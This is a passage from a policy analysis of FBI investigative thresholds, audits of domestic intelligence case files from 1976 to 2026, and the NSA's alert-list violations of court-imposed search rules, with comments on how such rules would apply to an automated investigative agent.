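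The 2008 guidelines kept two levels above assessments that need a predicate. A preliminary investigation requires an allegation or information indicative of a crime or a national security threat. A full investigation requires an articulable factual basis that "reasonably indicates" one. Levi's entry requirement had become the requirement for the second level.

| | Levi, 1976 | Smith, 1983 | Ashcroft, 2002 | Mukasey, 2008, with the FBI guide of 2024 |
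|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to start | Allegation or other information about political violence that breaks federal law | Allegation or information that needs a further look | Same for an inquiry; no facts for public events or web searches against terrorism | Authorized purpose and clear objective; no particular facts |
| Needed for a full investigation | Specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe | Facts or circumstances that reasonably indicate a violent enterprise | Same as 1983 | Articulable factual basis that reasonably indicates a crime or threat |
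| Who approves a full investigation | FBI headquarters | FBI headquarters | Head of field office, who notifies headquarters | Supervisor, with extra steps for sensitive matters |
| Time limit at the first stage | 90 days; headquarters may extend | 90 days; headquarters may extend by 30 at a time | 180 days; field office may extend twice by 90 | None for assessments of people or groups; review every 30 days |
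| Time limit on a full investigation | One year unless the Justice Department approves more | 180 days, renewable | One year, renewable | None |

*For 1983 and 2002, the rows on full investigations give the rules for domestic security and terrorist enterprises.*

### Whether the rules changed in 2025 or 2026

Neither the guidelines nor the operations guide appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026 GAO still treated the 2008 guidelines and the January 2024 edition of the guide as current. This is weak evidence because the FBI does not always disclose revisions promptly. GAO received excerpts of the 2024 edition only in June 2025, almost a year and a half after its release.

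The government's priorities changed in September 2025, when President Trump ordered a new strategy against domestic terrorism and organized political violence. In December, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors and federal agencies how to carry it out. In *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, Bondi (2025) ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism. She also directed the FBI's joint terrorism task forces, in which it works with local police, to "map the full network of culpable actors" behind such acts.

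In the memo, Bondi defined domestic terrorism as criminal conduct and wrote of people who "use violence or the threat of violence" to advance their agendas. But she then listed those agendas, including opposition to immigration enforcement, anti-capitalism and hostility towards traditional views on family and religion. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the memo turns domestic terrorism powers into a standing program against one ideological camp.

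Under the memo, the task forces had to stay within existing internal policies, so it did not lower any threshold. It could still affect whom the FBI looks at, because an assessment needs only an authorized purpose, and a statement of priorities gives the FBI purposes to cite. Under Levi's guidelines, a field office that received such a memo would have needed an allegation about some person or group.

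### What "solely" rules out

Bondi repeated in a footnote the usual safeguard that no investigation may rest solely on protected activity. A Department of Justice (2008) fact sheet on Mukasey's guidelines noted that the restriction covers keeping information as well as collecting it.

Under the operations guide, the clause blocks an assessment if every reason given for it is protected activity or a trait such as race or religion. The guide also excludes combinations of these factors, so a supervisor can't justify an assessment by citing a subject's religion together with their attendance at a march. But one reason of any other kind, however weak, satisfies the clause.

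The added reason may be serious enough to be worth checking no matter who is involved. In one of the guide's examples, which GAO recounts, a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat for three days and asked for marine charts. The guide does not allow an assessment on these facts alone, because they do not suggest a crime or a threat. If the men also asked the owner to circle military installations and nuclear power plants on the charts, an assessment may be appropriate.

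A trivial reason can also be enough to justify an assessment. Suppose a woman posts that the grid company is a disgrace and that she will march on Saturday. Both are protected, so the clause blocks an assessment. The investigator then adds that the march passes near a substation and might turn violent. Preventing arson is an authorized purpose, and reading the woman's posts has a rational relationship to it, so the assessment could go ahead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, made this objection in a 2022 comment to a federal privacy board. Its example of a pretext was an unsubstantiated claim that a protest could turn violent.

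The same addition would not justify a full investigation. Without the protected activity, only a route near a substation and a guess remain, and these do not reasonably indicate a crime. It would also have failed Levi's first test, because nobody had alleged that the woman would do anything violent. How well the clause protects people therefore depends on the factual threshold that applies with it, and Mukasey weakened the clause for assessments when he removed their threshold.

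An investigative agent makes this worse because it can nearly always find another fact. If it searches thousands of posts, purchases and contacts, it will find that almost any member of the movement has bought fuel, shared a map or followed somebody odd.

An agency with a serious reason to investigate one person can still come to suspect a whole category of people. In 2023 the FBI's Richmond office circulated an internal intelligence paper on a supposed link between racially motivated extremists and "radical traditionalist Catholic" ideology. The office had based the paper on a full domestic terrorism investigation, so it had a predicate. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2024), FBI inspectors found too little evidence for the link and concluded that the office had conflated its subjects' religious views with their extremist activities, but they found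 no malicious intent. The FBI then tightened its approval requirements for intelligence papers that touch on sensitive matters.

The clause still has some use when an order comes with no second reason. Jill Fields, the former FBI analyst in Los Angeles, had been trained repeatedly on the clause and concluded that the alleged order to investigate immigration protesters broke it. But she also alleges in her disclosure that supervisors encouraged staff not to put things in writing. If they did, an auditor might never find the order.

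Other wordings are harder to satisfy. The FBI's *DIOG Profiling Rules 2016* (2016) allowed investigators to consider whether a person shares the ethnicity of a criminal group's members, if this was "not the dominant factor" in focusing on that person. A trivial extra fact would not meet this test, but someone has to weigh the factors to apply it. A stricter method is to delete every protected fact from the record and check whether the remaining facts meet the threshold for investigation. This works only if the rules set a factual threshold.

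### Rules in New York, in shared databases and in Canada

New York City's police department operates under rules that a federal court can enforce. Activists sued the department in 1971 over political surveillance, and a judge approved a settlement in 1985. The Handschu settlement, named after the first plaintiff, Barbara Handschu, required the police to have specific information about crime before investigating political activity. It also gave authority over such investigations to a three-member board that included a civilian.

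In 2003 the judge relaxed the rules at the department's request and let it work under guidelines modeled on Ashcroft's. Lawsuits over the surveillance of Muslims led to a stricter version in 2017. Even a preliminary inquiry now requires articulable facts about possible unlawful activity, and investigations have presumptive time limits. A civilian lawyer attends meetings of the committee that reviews cases and can take concerns to the court.

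The 2017 version also bars investigations in which race, religion or ethnicity is "a substantial or motivating factor". An investigator cannot get around this by adding an innocent reason, as they could if the rule barred only investigations based "solely" on those factors. However, this list does not include political views, and an auditor has to work out what actually motivated the investigator, which is harder than reading a list of reasons.

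Local police who join the FBI's terrorism task forces typically follow the attorney general's guidelines, which are much looser than many local rules, according to *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing for Congress by the civil-liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent.

The federal rule on criminal intelligence databases, 28 CFR Part 23, applies later, when an agency wants to store information about a person in a shared police database. It requires reasonable suspicion only for that step. The agency must review each entry and either validate it or delete it within five years, and it must record who received the information and why. The rule does not restrict what an agency may look at, so the substation agent could read all 20,000 protesters' accounts without breaking it, provided that it put none of them into such a database.

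Under the Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act of 1984, the service may collect information about activities that it suspects, on reasonable grounds, of threatening the security of Canada, but only as far as is strictly necessary. The act defines these threats as espionage or sabotage, certain foreign-influenced activities, serious violence for political, religious or ideological ends, and attempts to overthrow the government. It excludes "lawful advocacy, protest or dissent" unless people engage in it in conjunction with one of these activities.

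The Canadian service therefore can't treat a protest as a threat merely by adding an unrelated purpose. It must link the protest to an activity on the list. Only Parliament can change the exclusion, whereas an American attorney general can rewrite the FBI's guidelines. The exclusion's weak point is the phrase "in conjunction with". If one of the 50 plotters marches with the movement, an investigator might claim that the whole march is in conjunction with sabotage. A careful reader would apply the exception only to the plotter, but the act does not state this limit.

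### The argument over strict and loose predicates

The main argument for looser rules is that investigators have to act before a crime. A detective who investigates a fire can start from the burned building, but an agency that wants to prevent the fire may have only scattered signs, none of them incriminating. If the agency needs facts before it can investigate, it may never get them, because it finds such facts by investigating. In *Joint Statement*, Mukasey and Mueller (2008) defended the new guidelines, arguing that the FBI needed authority and flexibility to prevent attacks. Robert Mueller was then the FBI's director.

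The warnings the FBI missed in 2001 gave this argument much of its force. In July an agent in Phoenix, who suspected that extremists were training as pilots, suggested listing the country's flight schools and seeking visa information about their foreign applicants. He had no allegation against most of those students, and headquarters did not act on his suggestion. In August agents in Minneapolis could not persuade headquarters to seek a warrant to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. Ashcroft complained in 2002 that old guidelines had kept agents away from public events that any citizen could attend.

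An assessment can also spare people a more intrusive investigation. An agent with a weak tip can check a few records, clear the person and stop. Without that option, the agent has to ignore the tip or exaggerate it to justify the more intrusive investigation. The possible harms are also very unequal, since a missed plot may kill thousands of people, while most people whose records the FBI checks never find out.

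Civil-liberties groups reply that removing the predicate was unnecessary and dangerous. When Mukasey issued his guidelines, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to assessments in its *Fact Sheet* (2008). The ACLU had reviewed a draft at the Justice Department's invitation, but the final version left out the changes it wanted. The Brennan Center called the factual predicate one of the key reforms from the Church Committee's investigation, and argued that removing it let agents choose targets by ideology, race or religion.

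Levi's text supports part of this reply. It covered activities that "will involve" violence and let a field office begin on an allegation alone, so it did not make the FBI wait for a crime. There is also little support for the claim that strict predicates caused the failures of 2001. The agents in Minneapolis had already opened an investigation, but headquarters' view of the evidence needed for a search warrant stopped them. The Justice Department's introduction to the 2008 guidelines quotes official inquiries that called for more domestic collection, better analysis and fewer barriers between intelligence and law enforcement. The quoted passages do not identify the need for a factual predicate as a cause of the failures.

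Assessments did not end the missed warnings either. GAO notes that in 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the FBI had assessed certain people who later carried out terrorist attacks. The FBI had already looked at these people, so a lower threshold for doing so would not have helped.

The Phoenix proposal remains the best argument for a looser rule. It began with a pattern, and a predicate about a named person would have come too late. But it supports searching for a pattern more than it supports examining everyone who fits one. A rule could let agents compile the list of flight schools and still require a specific fact before they looked into a particular student. The 2008 guidelines require no such fact for either step.

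Looser rules did less harm when each assessment took an employee's time, because a field office that could assess anyone still had to choose whom to assess. An investigative agent removes much of that limit, so the reasons for letting a human investigator follow a hunch do not by themselves justify letting software follow every hunch at once.

### The parts that recur

These rules all set a threshold, but at different points. Levi required an allegation before the FBI looked at anyone, while the database rule requires suspicion only before an agency stores a name. An investigative agent needs a threshold before it reads an account, since reading and storing can happen in the same step. Courts have applied a related standard, reasonable articulable suspicion, to searches of telephone records.

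The FBI's rules also match methods to evidence, so weaker evidence permits only milder methods. A method has usually counted as mild if it is easy or uses public sources. That standard made more sense when an employee read a few public posts than it does when software can combine ten years of posts with purchased data. An operator would instead have to rate a method by what it reveals about a person.

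*Approval* means that a second person must agree before the investigator takes the next step. Levi required headquarters to approve full investigations, but later attorneys general moved most such decisions to the field. Headquarters approval doesn't guarantee a sound decision, given headquarters' record in the NAACP and King cases. New York's civilian lawyer, who can go to court, is more independent of the people who want the investigation.

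*Expiry* works best if an investigation ends unless someone justifies continuing it. Levi's 90-day limit required new facts for an extension. A 30-day review without such a requirement can become a formality. Files need their own expiry dates, because closing an investigation does not remove a name from a database.

*Special handling* adds checks for sensitive subjects. The FBI uses the label "sensitive investigative matter" for cases that involve political candidates, public officials, the news media, and religious or political organizations and their prominent members. A lawyer must review such an assessment and a senior official must approve it, even if its sensitivity emerges only after it has begun. Because the label applies mainly to institutions and prominent people, an assessment of the movement against the power line would probably qualify, but 20,000 separate assessments of its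 ordinary members might not.

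## Audits of case files before and after the rules

Predicate rules are based on the assumption that investigators who start with stronger facts more often find someone worth investigating. The General Accounting Office could test this because its staff drew FBI cases at random, whereas the Church Committee had chosen its cases for their lessons. The office published its results in February 1976, six weeks before Levi's guidelines took effect, and followed up in 1977. The agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, returned to the subject in January 2026.

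### Evidence at the start and results at the end

The auditors sampled 898 of the 19,659 domestic intelligence cases that ten FBI field offices of different sizes had worked on in 1974. Of the sampled cases, 797 were about individuals, and the rest were about organizations or were administrative files. The ten offices had about 35 percent of the national caseload, but the auditors did not choose them at random, so the results describe those offices better than they describe the whole FBI.

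The FBI's manual gave little guidance on how much evidence an agent needed to open a case, so the auditors devised three grades. Hard evidence indicated that someone was definitely a leader or member of a group the FBI considered subversive or extremist, or was willing to commit violence for such a cause. An informant's statement that a man "is a member" was enough. Medium evidence pointed to a looser tie, such as attending a meeting or being on a mailing list. Soft evidence showed only a possible connection, such as a phone call from a member. The auditors then compared these grades with what each investigation had established.

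| Evidence at the start | Cases | Leader, member or violence-prone person | Weaker association | No association found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 263 | 212 (81%) | 3 (1%) | 48 (18%) |
| Medium | 263 | 129 (49%) | 40 (15%) | 94 (36%) |
| Soft | 271 | 33 (12%) | 6 (2%) | 232 (86%) |

When the FBI opened cases on soft evidence, it investigated about eight people for every one it identified as a leader, member or violence-prone person. The ratio was two to one for medium evidence and little more than one to one for hard evidence. If the FBI had refused to open cases on soft evidence, it would have investigated a third fewer people and missed 33 of the 374 it identified, or 9 percent. If it had required hard evidence, it would have missed 162, or 43 percent. These figures support a threshold that excludes the weakest leads without requiring near-proof.

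Some of the soft evidence was very weak. The FBI investigated one man because his car was parked near a meeting of a white extremist group, and found that he lived nearby. In another case, local police had visited a secluded house and thought the occupants might be involved in "illegal or radical activity" because of their looks, living quarters and reactions. The FBI also opened a case to find out whether a member of a black extremist organization had a husband, so that it could investigate him too, but it could not find one.

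The quality of the evidence depended heavily on its source. Informants prompted 48 percent of the cases, and only 17 percent of those rested on soft evidence. Soft evidence was the basis for 54 percent of the cases that began with the police and 75 percent of those that began with other state and local agencies, mainly voter registration offices and prison departments. Informants could often describe what a person did in a group, while records usually showed only that two names were connected. An investigative agent that searches records and public accounts will mostly find such connections.

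### A search by category in Sacramento

The FBI's Sacramento office ran a search like one an autonomous investigative agent might run. The FBI had found that fugitives from Weatherman, a violent left-wing group, had applied for California driver's licenses under false names and refused to give a thumbprint, which was optional. In March 1973 the office began collecting the names of other applicants who had refused and who met certain criteria for race, age and driving history.

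The trial led to 427 investigations. In 108 of them, the FBI found the person was using a false name, for reasons that ranged from a bad driving record to fraud, narcotics and extremism. It considered this a success and widened the search from Weatherman fugitives to extremists and subversives of any kind. In 1975 the state's licensing department reminded its staff that thumbprints were optional, and 10 to 15 percent of applicants then declined. The Sacramento office, which received the names of those who met its criteria, opened about 80 cases a month that year.

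The program never caught a Weatherman fugitive. The auditors' random sample included 20 of its cases, and none of the 20 people turned out to be a leader or member of a subversive or extremist group. The FBI still defended the program as useful because about a quarter of the cases produced information, though most of that information concerned violations of state or local law.

FBI policy required a stated predicate for each case. The office met this requirement with one standard paragraph saying that the subject might be engaged in activities that could violate laws on anything from smuggling to sedition. Software could attach the same paragraph to a million names. A rule that requires a written predicate therefore also needs to require that the text include a fact about the subject that would be false of most other people.

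### Membership is not guilt

The 81 percent figure for hard evidence measures how often the FBI confirmed that a person belonged to a group or was prone to violence, not how often it found a criminal. The FBI referred 24 of the 797 individuals (3 percent) for prosecution. Prosecutors charged ten and convicted eight. Weighted to represent all the individual cases in the ten offices, the conviction rate was 1.3 percent.

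All 24 referrals were for ordinary crimes, and none involved the internal security laws under which the FBI was investigating these people. One man had bombed a theater, but another had used false identification in swindles and forgery. The auditors broke the convictions down by field office rather than by grade of evidence, so we can't tell whether hard evidence predicted crime any better than soft evidence did.

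The FBI also rarely got advance warning of planned activities. It did so in 17 of the 797 cases, or about 2 percent, and learned of 29 activities in total. At least 15 of these were apparently illegal or violent, such as a plan to ambush police. Others were demonstrations, and one was a plan to embarrass a foreign ambassador with questions during a campus visit. The auditors could seldom find out what happened next, though they did record that the bridge targeted in an alleged bombing conspiracy was still standing.

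Files on organizations contained more warnings than files on individuals. Of the 101 files in the sample that were not about individuals, 21 included at least one warning, although only 14 of the 119 planned activities they recorded were potentially violent. The comparison is rough because these files covered many people and often many years, but it fits the auditors' advice that the FBI concentrate on the groups most prone to violence instead of opening a file on everyone connected to a suspect group.

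The link between evidence and result is also partly circular, because hard evidence usually meant evidence of membership and the auditors mostly measured membership as the result. The FBI consulted informants in 83 percent of the investigations, so in some cases the same person may have supplied both the first report and the confirmation. Circularity does not easily explain the 18 percent of hard-evidence cases in which the FBI found no association at all, since the starting evidence had indicated one.

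The FBI objected to being judged by percentages. It told the auditors that several of the warnings might have saved lives, and asked how anyone could put a value on that. It also argued that finding no link to a suspect group is a positive result. The auditors saw some merit in this but replied that about half of all cases ended this way, which raised doubts about the decision to open them. They conceded that watching these groups might have prevented violence in ways that could not be documented in the files.

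The same distinction matters in the substation case. An agent that looks for members of the movement against the power line could correctly identify all 20,000 members without finding an arsonist. Requiring strong evidence protects people only if the criterion describes conduct, such as planning a fire, because evidence of membership in a lawful movement is easy to get and usually correct.

### How much the 1976 rules changed

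For the follow-up, the auditors sampled 319 cases from 2,431 investigative matters that five field offices had handled between April and November 1976. Nationally, the FBI's domestic intelligence work had shrunk. Keller reported that the FBI had investigated 157 organizations in 1974 but only 17 in October 1977. The number of agents on this work fell from an estimated 788 to 143, and the number of informants from about 1,100 to about 100. Pending investigative matters, the FBI's measure of workload, fell by 93 percent in two years.

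| Date | Pending matters | Auditors' main explanation for the fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 1975 | 9,814 | |
| March 31, 1976 | 4,868 | An FBI management policy of "quality over quantity" |
| August 31, 1976 | 2,856 | Levi's guidelines and the Justice Department's first reviews |
| September 30, 1976 | 1,433 | A stricter policy of the FBI's own and a review of all open cases |
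| June 30, 1977 | 642 | Closure of several investigations of organizations; transfer of some cases to other categories |

More than half of this fall happened before Levi's guidelines took effect on April 5, 1976. New investigations had been falling for longer, from a peak in fiscal year 1972 to a level 58 percent lower by 1975. FBI officials attributed the early decline to less militant protest groups and to tighter criteria the FBI had adopted in 1973. The auditors added that questions from outside inquiries had discouraged new cases. They gave the continued calm among protest movements as one of two overriding explanations for the whole decline.

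The "quality over quantity" policy of August 1975 gave field offices more freedom to close marginal cases. It also ended the FBI's use of caseload as the main basis for dividing resources among them. Until then, a field office that closed its weak cases had risked losing staff or money. This detail is important because the Church Committee's volumes contain little direct evidence that the FBI rewarded large caseloads. Pending matters halved within about seven months of the change, but protests had also calmed and there were congressional inquiries, so it is impossible to isolate the policy's effect.

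The auditors named the guidelines as the primary cause of only one step, from March to August 1976, which accounts for 22 percent of the total fall. Even if the guidelines also caused every later closure, they would explain 46 percent. Officials may have closed some cases early because they knew that rules were coming, which would raise both figures. But the last step includes cases on the Communist Party, false identities and civil disturbances that the FBI only moved to other categories. It had done something similar in the 1950s, when it moved names from the Security Index to a second list. The auditors examined trends in related categories for signs that the old work was continuing under new names and found none. The rules probably caused between a fifth and a half of the decline.

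The rules had a clearer effect on deadlines. The FBI's manual had already limited preliminary inquiries to 90 days before Levi wrote his guidelines, but in the first audit 73 percent of the inquiries ran longer. In two-thirds of these cases, the field office had not told headquarters. One field office investigated 14 people who had each attended at least one meeting of a college group, and it kept investigating all of them past the deadline without reporting it.

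In the follow-up sample, 20 of 58 preliminary investigations (34 percent) ran over 90 days, and the field office had requested an extension for 13 of those 20. Headquarters had not learned of seven of the 58, but five of those seven had closed soon after they began. The 90-day limit had not changed, but field offices now had to report every investigation when they opened it, so headquarters could see which were running late.

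A small comparison in the first audit supports this explanation. In January 1974 FBI inspectors began checking at least a quarter of closed files on "subversives" for missed deadlines, but apparently did not check files on "extremists" for them. In four of the five offices they inspected that year, staff left a smaller share of overdue inquiries unreported for subversives than for extremists. In Springfield, the shares were 28 percent and 100 percent. But most inquiries in both categories still ran late.

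It is less clear that the rules helped the FBI choose better cases. If the rules had mainly removed worthless cases, a larger share of the remaining cases should have produced results. Only 10 of the 319 cases in the follow-up audit, or 3 percent, had tangible results, such as helping to convict five members of a group in connection with bombings and shootings. The first audit counted results differently, but its rates were similarly low. The follow-up came too early to be a good test, because its sample included cases opened before the guidelines.

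There was little sign that the narrower rules had done harm. FBI agents complained that they could no longer direct informants into a group during a preliminary investigation, but they could not give the auditors an example of a case this had harmed. Some agents and a Justice Department attorney expected that the FBI would now seldom learn of a group's intentions until the group had committed a crime. The attorney considered this realistic because the FBI had rarely obtained advance warnings under the looser rules.

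### Later audits of procedure

Later audits have mostly checked whether investigators followed procedure and have revealed less about the quality of their evidence. In 2016 New York City's inspector general for the police reviewed the department's investigations of political activity under the Handschu guidelines. The department could give a valid basis for opening the cases reviewed, but more than half of them had continued after their authorization expired. More than 95 percent of the cases concerned Muslims or political activity associated with Islam. An auditor who approved each file separately would not have noticed this concentration.

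In 2019 the FBI audited its own handling of sensitive investigative matters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, uncovered the audit through a lawsuit, and The Washington Times (2022) published the findings. The auditors reviewed 353 cases from the 18 months to June 2019, less than half of the total, and found 747 errors, slightly more than two per case. More than half of the cases reviewed (191) involved public officials, 11 involved the news media and 10 involved political candidates.

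About 70 percent of the errors concerned approvals, notifications and administrative matters. According to The Washington Times (2022), several senators wrote that the number of cases with violations suggested "a pattern and practice of evading the rules". The total is a poor guide to how serious the violations were, because it counts late paperwork and missing authority alike. A better indicator is that 39 investigations, about one in nine of the cases reviewed, lacked the required approval from the head of the field office. This approval is one of the main safeguards for sensitive cases, so its absence is more than a clerical error. But the audit did not report how many of the cases led to prosecutions, and an investigation without approval may still have had a sound basis.

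GAO's January 2026 audit covers far more cases, but each in less detail. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024. About 124,000 of them sought information about particular activities or the people and groups involved, often after a tip from the public, and the FBI converted 14 percent of these into investigations. The other 3,000 or so dealt with broader threats or vulnerabilities in a field office's area, and the FBI converted 6 percent of those.

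These rates can support either side of the argument over assessments. FBI officials told GAO that many leads turn out not to be credible, so closing 86 percent may show that assessments clear people without a more intrusive investigation. It could equally show that agents look into about six people or groups without result for every one that warrants further investigation. The time assessments take somewhat weakens the more favorable interpretation. Of the roughly 107,000 assessments of the first type that led to no investigation, the FBI closed 63 percent within 60 days, while about 39,000 stayed open longer. GAO used the FBI's database and did not grade the evidence in individual files, as earlier audits had, so it can't determine whether the weakest tips produced most of the assessments that led to no investigation.

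About 1,200 of the assessments, fewer than 1 percent, were labeled sensitive. The FBI converted 48 percent of those of the first type into investigations, more than three times the general rate. These cases require legal review and senior approval, which may have kept weak ones from being opened. If so, that would be a good argument for such review. But public officials were the largest category, and tips about them may be better than other tips. The label also covers cases in which the official is the possible victim. The figures therefore do not show that looking into political or religious groups is especially productive.

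### Self-reporting and the four-year cycle

Between audits, the FBI relies on its staff to report their own violations. GAO counted about 160 self-reported cases of substantial noncompliance in assessments over six fiscal years. Justice Department reviewers found a very different rate when they examined 988 files from 2018 through 2024, which included both assessments and tips that the FBI had recorded without opening an assessment. About 5 percent of the files lacked a sufficient authorized purpose, and about 7 percent involved methods that the rules did not allow at that stage.

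The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the reviewers looked only at national security files and the self-reports cover only substantial violations. But if even 1 percent of the assessments about activities, people and groups had a serious fault, that would be about 1,240 assessments. FBI compliance officials told GAO that self-reporting probably undercounts violations. The FBI also uses these reports to help decide which subjects to audit, so staff who report nothing make an audit of their work less likely.

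Supervisors' regular reviews do not close this gap. Since 2020, supervisors have met the 30-day review deadline for about 97 percent of the assessments that GAO could check, yet the Justice Department still found the errors. One of its reviews, which covered a small sample, found two assessments in which agents had investigated people solely because of protected activity, which even the weak "solely" clause forbids.

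The Justice Department reviews about 15 of the FBI's 56 field offices a year, so each office's turn comes about every four years. The FBI's own inspectors visit each office every four to five years. In 2023, eight of the 15 offices under review received the same recommendation about authorized purposes, but the FBI did not share it with the offices still awaiting review. Both the FBI and the Justice Department told GAO they saw no meaningful trends in these reviews, but the Justice Department provided no supporting analysis when GAO asked for it. The FBI has since agreed to consider better ways of finding violations and to decide which findings its offices should share.

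On a four-year cycle, an investigative agent could repeat one misreading of its targeting criteria more than 127,000 times before the auditors came back.

### What never reaches the file

An auditor who samples case files can't select a case that nobody opened. During the 1977 follow-up, the auditors came across investigations of people with no case of their own by accident, in files about other people. In one, the FBI was investigating a member of an organization and learned of one of his associates, and then of two people the associate knew. A field office checked on one of these two with the telephone company, the licensing department, the voter registrar and the police. It also telephoned his workplace on the pretext of gathering information for jury duty. The office put the results in the original subject's file, opened no case on the man and did not tell headquarters.

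Two headquarters officials defended this to the auditors, arguing that it was not a preliminary investigation because nobody had alleged that the man was doing anything that would justify one. A third official, who had helped draft the FBI's policy, said that agents should not have identified such people at all without an allegation. If the first two officials were right, the FBI had to report an inquiry about a person only when it had some reason to suspect them.

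The problem persists. Justice Department reviewers found that 24 of the FBI's 56 field offices had used methods reserved for assessments on tips without opening an assessment. Most often, an agent had interviewed someone other than the person who sent the tip. The reviewers could find this only because the FBI had recorded the tips.

The auditors of the 1970s also relied on the FBI for information about its recorded cases. The attorney general and the FBI's director refused them access to the files, so FBI agents wrote a summary of each case in the sample. To check the summaries, the auditors proposed choosing a random digit for each case and reading only the documents whose serial numbers ended in that digit, with informants' names removed. The attorney general rejected this and offered instead to nominate six of his department's employees, from whom the House Judiciary Committee could choose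 three to do the checking. For the 1977 follow-up, the FBI let the auditors compare summaries with copies of randomly selected documents, but not with the originals.

The auditors had no evidence that agents had distorted the summaries. Any distortion would presumably have favored the FBI, which makes the unflattering results, such as the half of all cases with no association, more credible. The link between evidence and outcome is more vulnerable to distortion, because an agent who knew that a case had ended well might have described the initial evidence as stronger than it had seemed at the time, exaggerating the difference between hard and soft evidence. A record of the predicate that nobody can edit after the investigation begins would remove this doubt.

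The FBI also withheld its files of allegations that it had chosen not to investigate, so the auditors could not tell how many weak leads each office had sensibly ignored or how many dangerous people it had missed. The auditors could count the people about whom the FBI had found nothing, but the summaries were not detailed enough to show how an investigation had affected the rights of the person investigated.

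## Automated searches under court supervision

From May 2006 to January 2009, software at the National Security Agency (NSA) searched Americans' telephone records every day in a way that a court had prohibited, while the agency assured the court that it was following the rules. This happened even though software can log every search it runs, which ought to make automated searches easier to supervise than the FBI inquiries that agents never wrote down and auditors of case files could not examine.

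### The alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the NSA to collect American call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating. In an order of March 2, 2009, the court wrote that this would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse, but it had agreed because the government swore that the records were vital to finding terrorists and proposed strict rules for searching them (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009).

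The main rule required *reasonable articulable suspicion*. Before searching the records with a telephone number, NSA needed facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect that the number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. For an American's number, the suspicion could not rest solely on protected activity. Once a number was approved, an analyst could list its contacts, then their contacts, up to three steps away, a process NSA called contact chaining.

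Before the court set its rule, NSA already had an automated process called the alert list. The list held phone numbers that interested NSA's counterterrorism analysts, including many whose calls the agency was intercepting under other rules that required no such suspicion. Software compared these numbers with incoming call data and notified analysts when, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one.

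The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) describes how NSA connected the new records to this process. The day after the court's first order, the agency's intelligence staff sent draft procedures to its lawyers. A lawyer approved them the same day and added a reminder that analysts had to meet the suspicion standard before they searched "archived data". The next day, the head of the counterterrorism organization had the list rebuilt to include only numbers associated with the groups in the court's order. Staff then divided it into approved and unapproved numbers. A match on an approved number could start contact chaining automatically, while a match on an unapproved one only alerted an analyst, who could decide whether the number met the standard.

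This safeguard came too late, because the software compared each number with the day's call records before anyone checked whether the number had approval. On January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11 percent, had approval.

NSA staff believed that the rule did not cover this comparison. The court had restricted access to "archived data", a term that NSA used only for records in its analysts' databases, so staff thought that records still arriving were unrestricted. The court replied that this interpretation "strains credulity". NSA decided when to archive a record, so it could have avoided the rule by waiting. NSA also pointed out that the procedures resembled those for its other collections. The court thought that this, if true, was the cause of the problem, because it meant that NSA had handled the records as if no special limits applied to them.

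NSA later reviewed the 275 reports it had issued from the program and found that none came from chaining on an unapproved number. But in one case, an unapproved number set off an alert, a supervisor then approved it, and the resulting search produced 11 new numbers for the FBI. The comparison had therefore influenced which numbers NSA considered for approval. It also became more intrusive in January 2008, when NSA began showing analysts the American number that the alerts had previously hidden.

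### Why the court did not know

NSA told the court in its first report, in August 2006, that it placed a foreign number on the alert list only if the number met the suspicion standard. It gave the size of the list as 3,980, but this was the count of approved numbers in a separate table. NSA repeated this description of the list in every later report until December 2008.

The lawyer who drafted the first report had misunderstood the process. He asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true", but the main reviewer on the intelligence side let his description of it stand, thinking it legally correct because nobody could start a chain from an unapproved number. Neither the lawyers nor the intelligence staff realized they had misunderstood each other's terms, so nobody corrected the description.

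Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had had a complete technical understanding of the system. This explains only part of the failure, because his declaration also lists the employees who knew, or may have known, that the list contained unapproved numbers. Five of those who had known since May 2006, including two lawyers, were on the distribution list for the reports. They did not need to understand the whole system to notice that one sentence was wrong. The Department of Justice argued that nobody had meant to deceive the court. The court did not rule on motives, but found that the misstatements had prevented it from stopping daily violations for more than two years.

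NSA's internal reviews missed the automated comparison because they focused on whether analysts had approval before they started a chain. Nobody had classed the comparison as a search, so it was not audited as one. The practice came to light on January 9, 2009, when Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at NSA and then emailed the agency to confirm how the list worked.

### Repairs that failed

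NSA had already reported a different problem, in which 31 analysts searched the call records over five days in April 2008 without knowing it. They used 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion standard. NSA suspended their access, retrained them, and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to these records and acknowledge it.

The new version of the tool made analysts confirm which records they were searching, but it still accepted unapproved numbers. One analyst failed to install it and searched with five more unapproved numbers. Between December 2008 and January 2009, two others used 280 unapproved numbers, apparently with the new version installed.

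In January 2009 NSA tried to repair the alert list. It set the software to delete any match on an unapproved number and began to build a new list of approved numbers. It then discovered that it had loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down on January 24. In February, a review of the whole system found that another automated tool had also been searching with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

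NSA then installed software to block both automated and manual searches with unapproved numbers, and the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that nothing more was needed. The court disagreed, writing that it could not accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that the agency had solved a problem. It noted that in a separate matter, an NSA filter meant to prevent excessive collection had not worked since the agency switched on the site in July 2008, and that nobody had noticed for about six months.

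The court let NSA keep collecting the records but required it to get permission, case by case, before searching them for intelligence. In a life-threatening emergency, NSA could search first but had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day, giving the number and the facts behind the suspicion. Technical staff could still open the records to test and repair the system. The court also required an affidavit stating that NSA had tested its repairs and shown that they worked.

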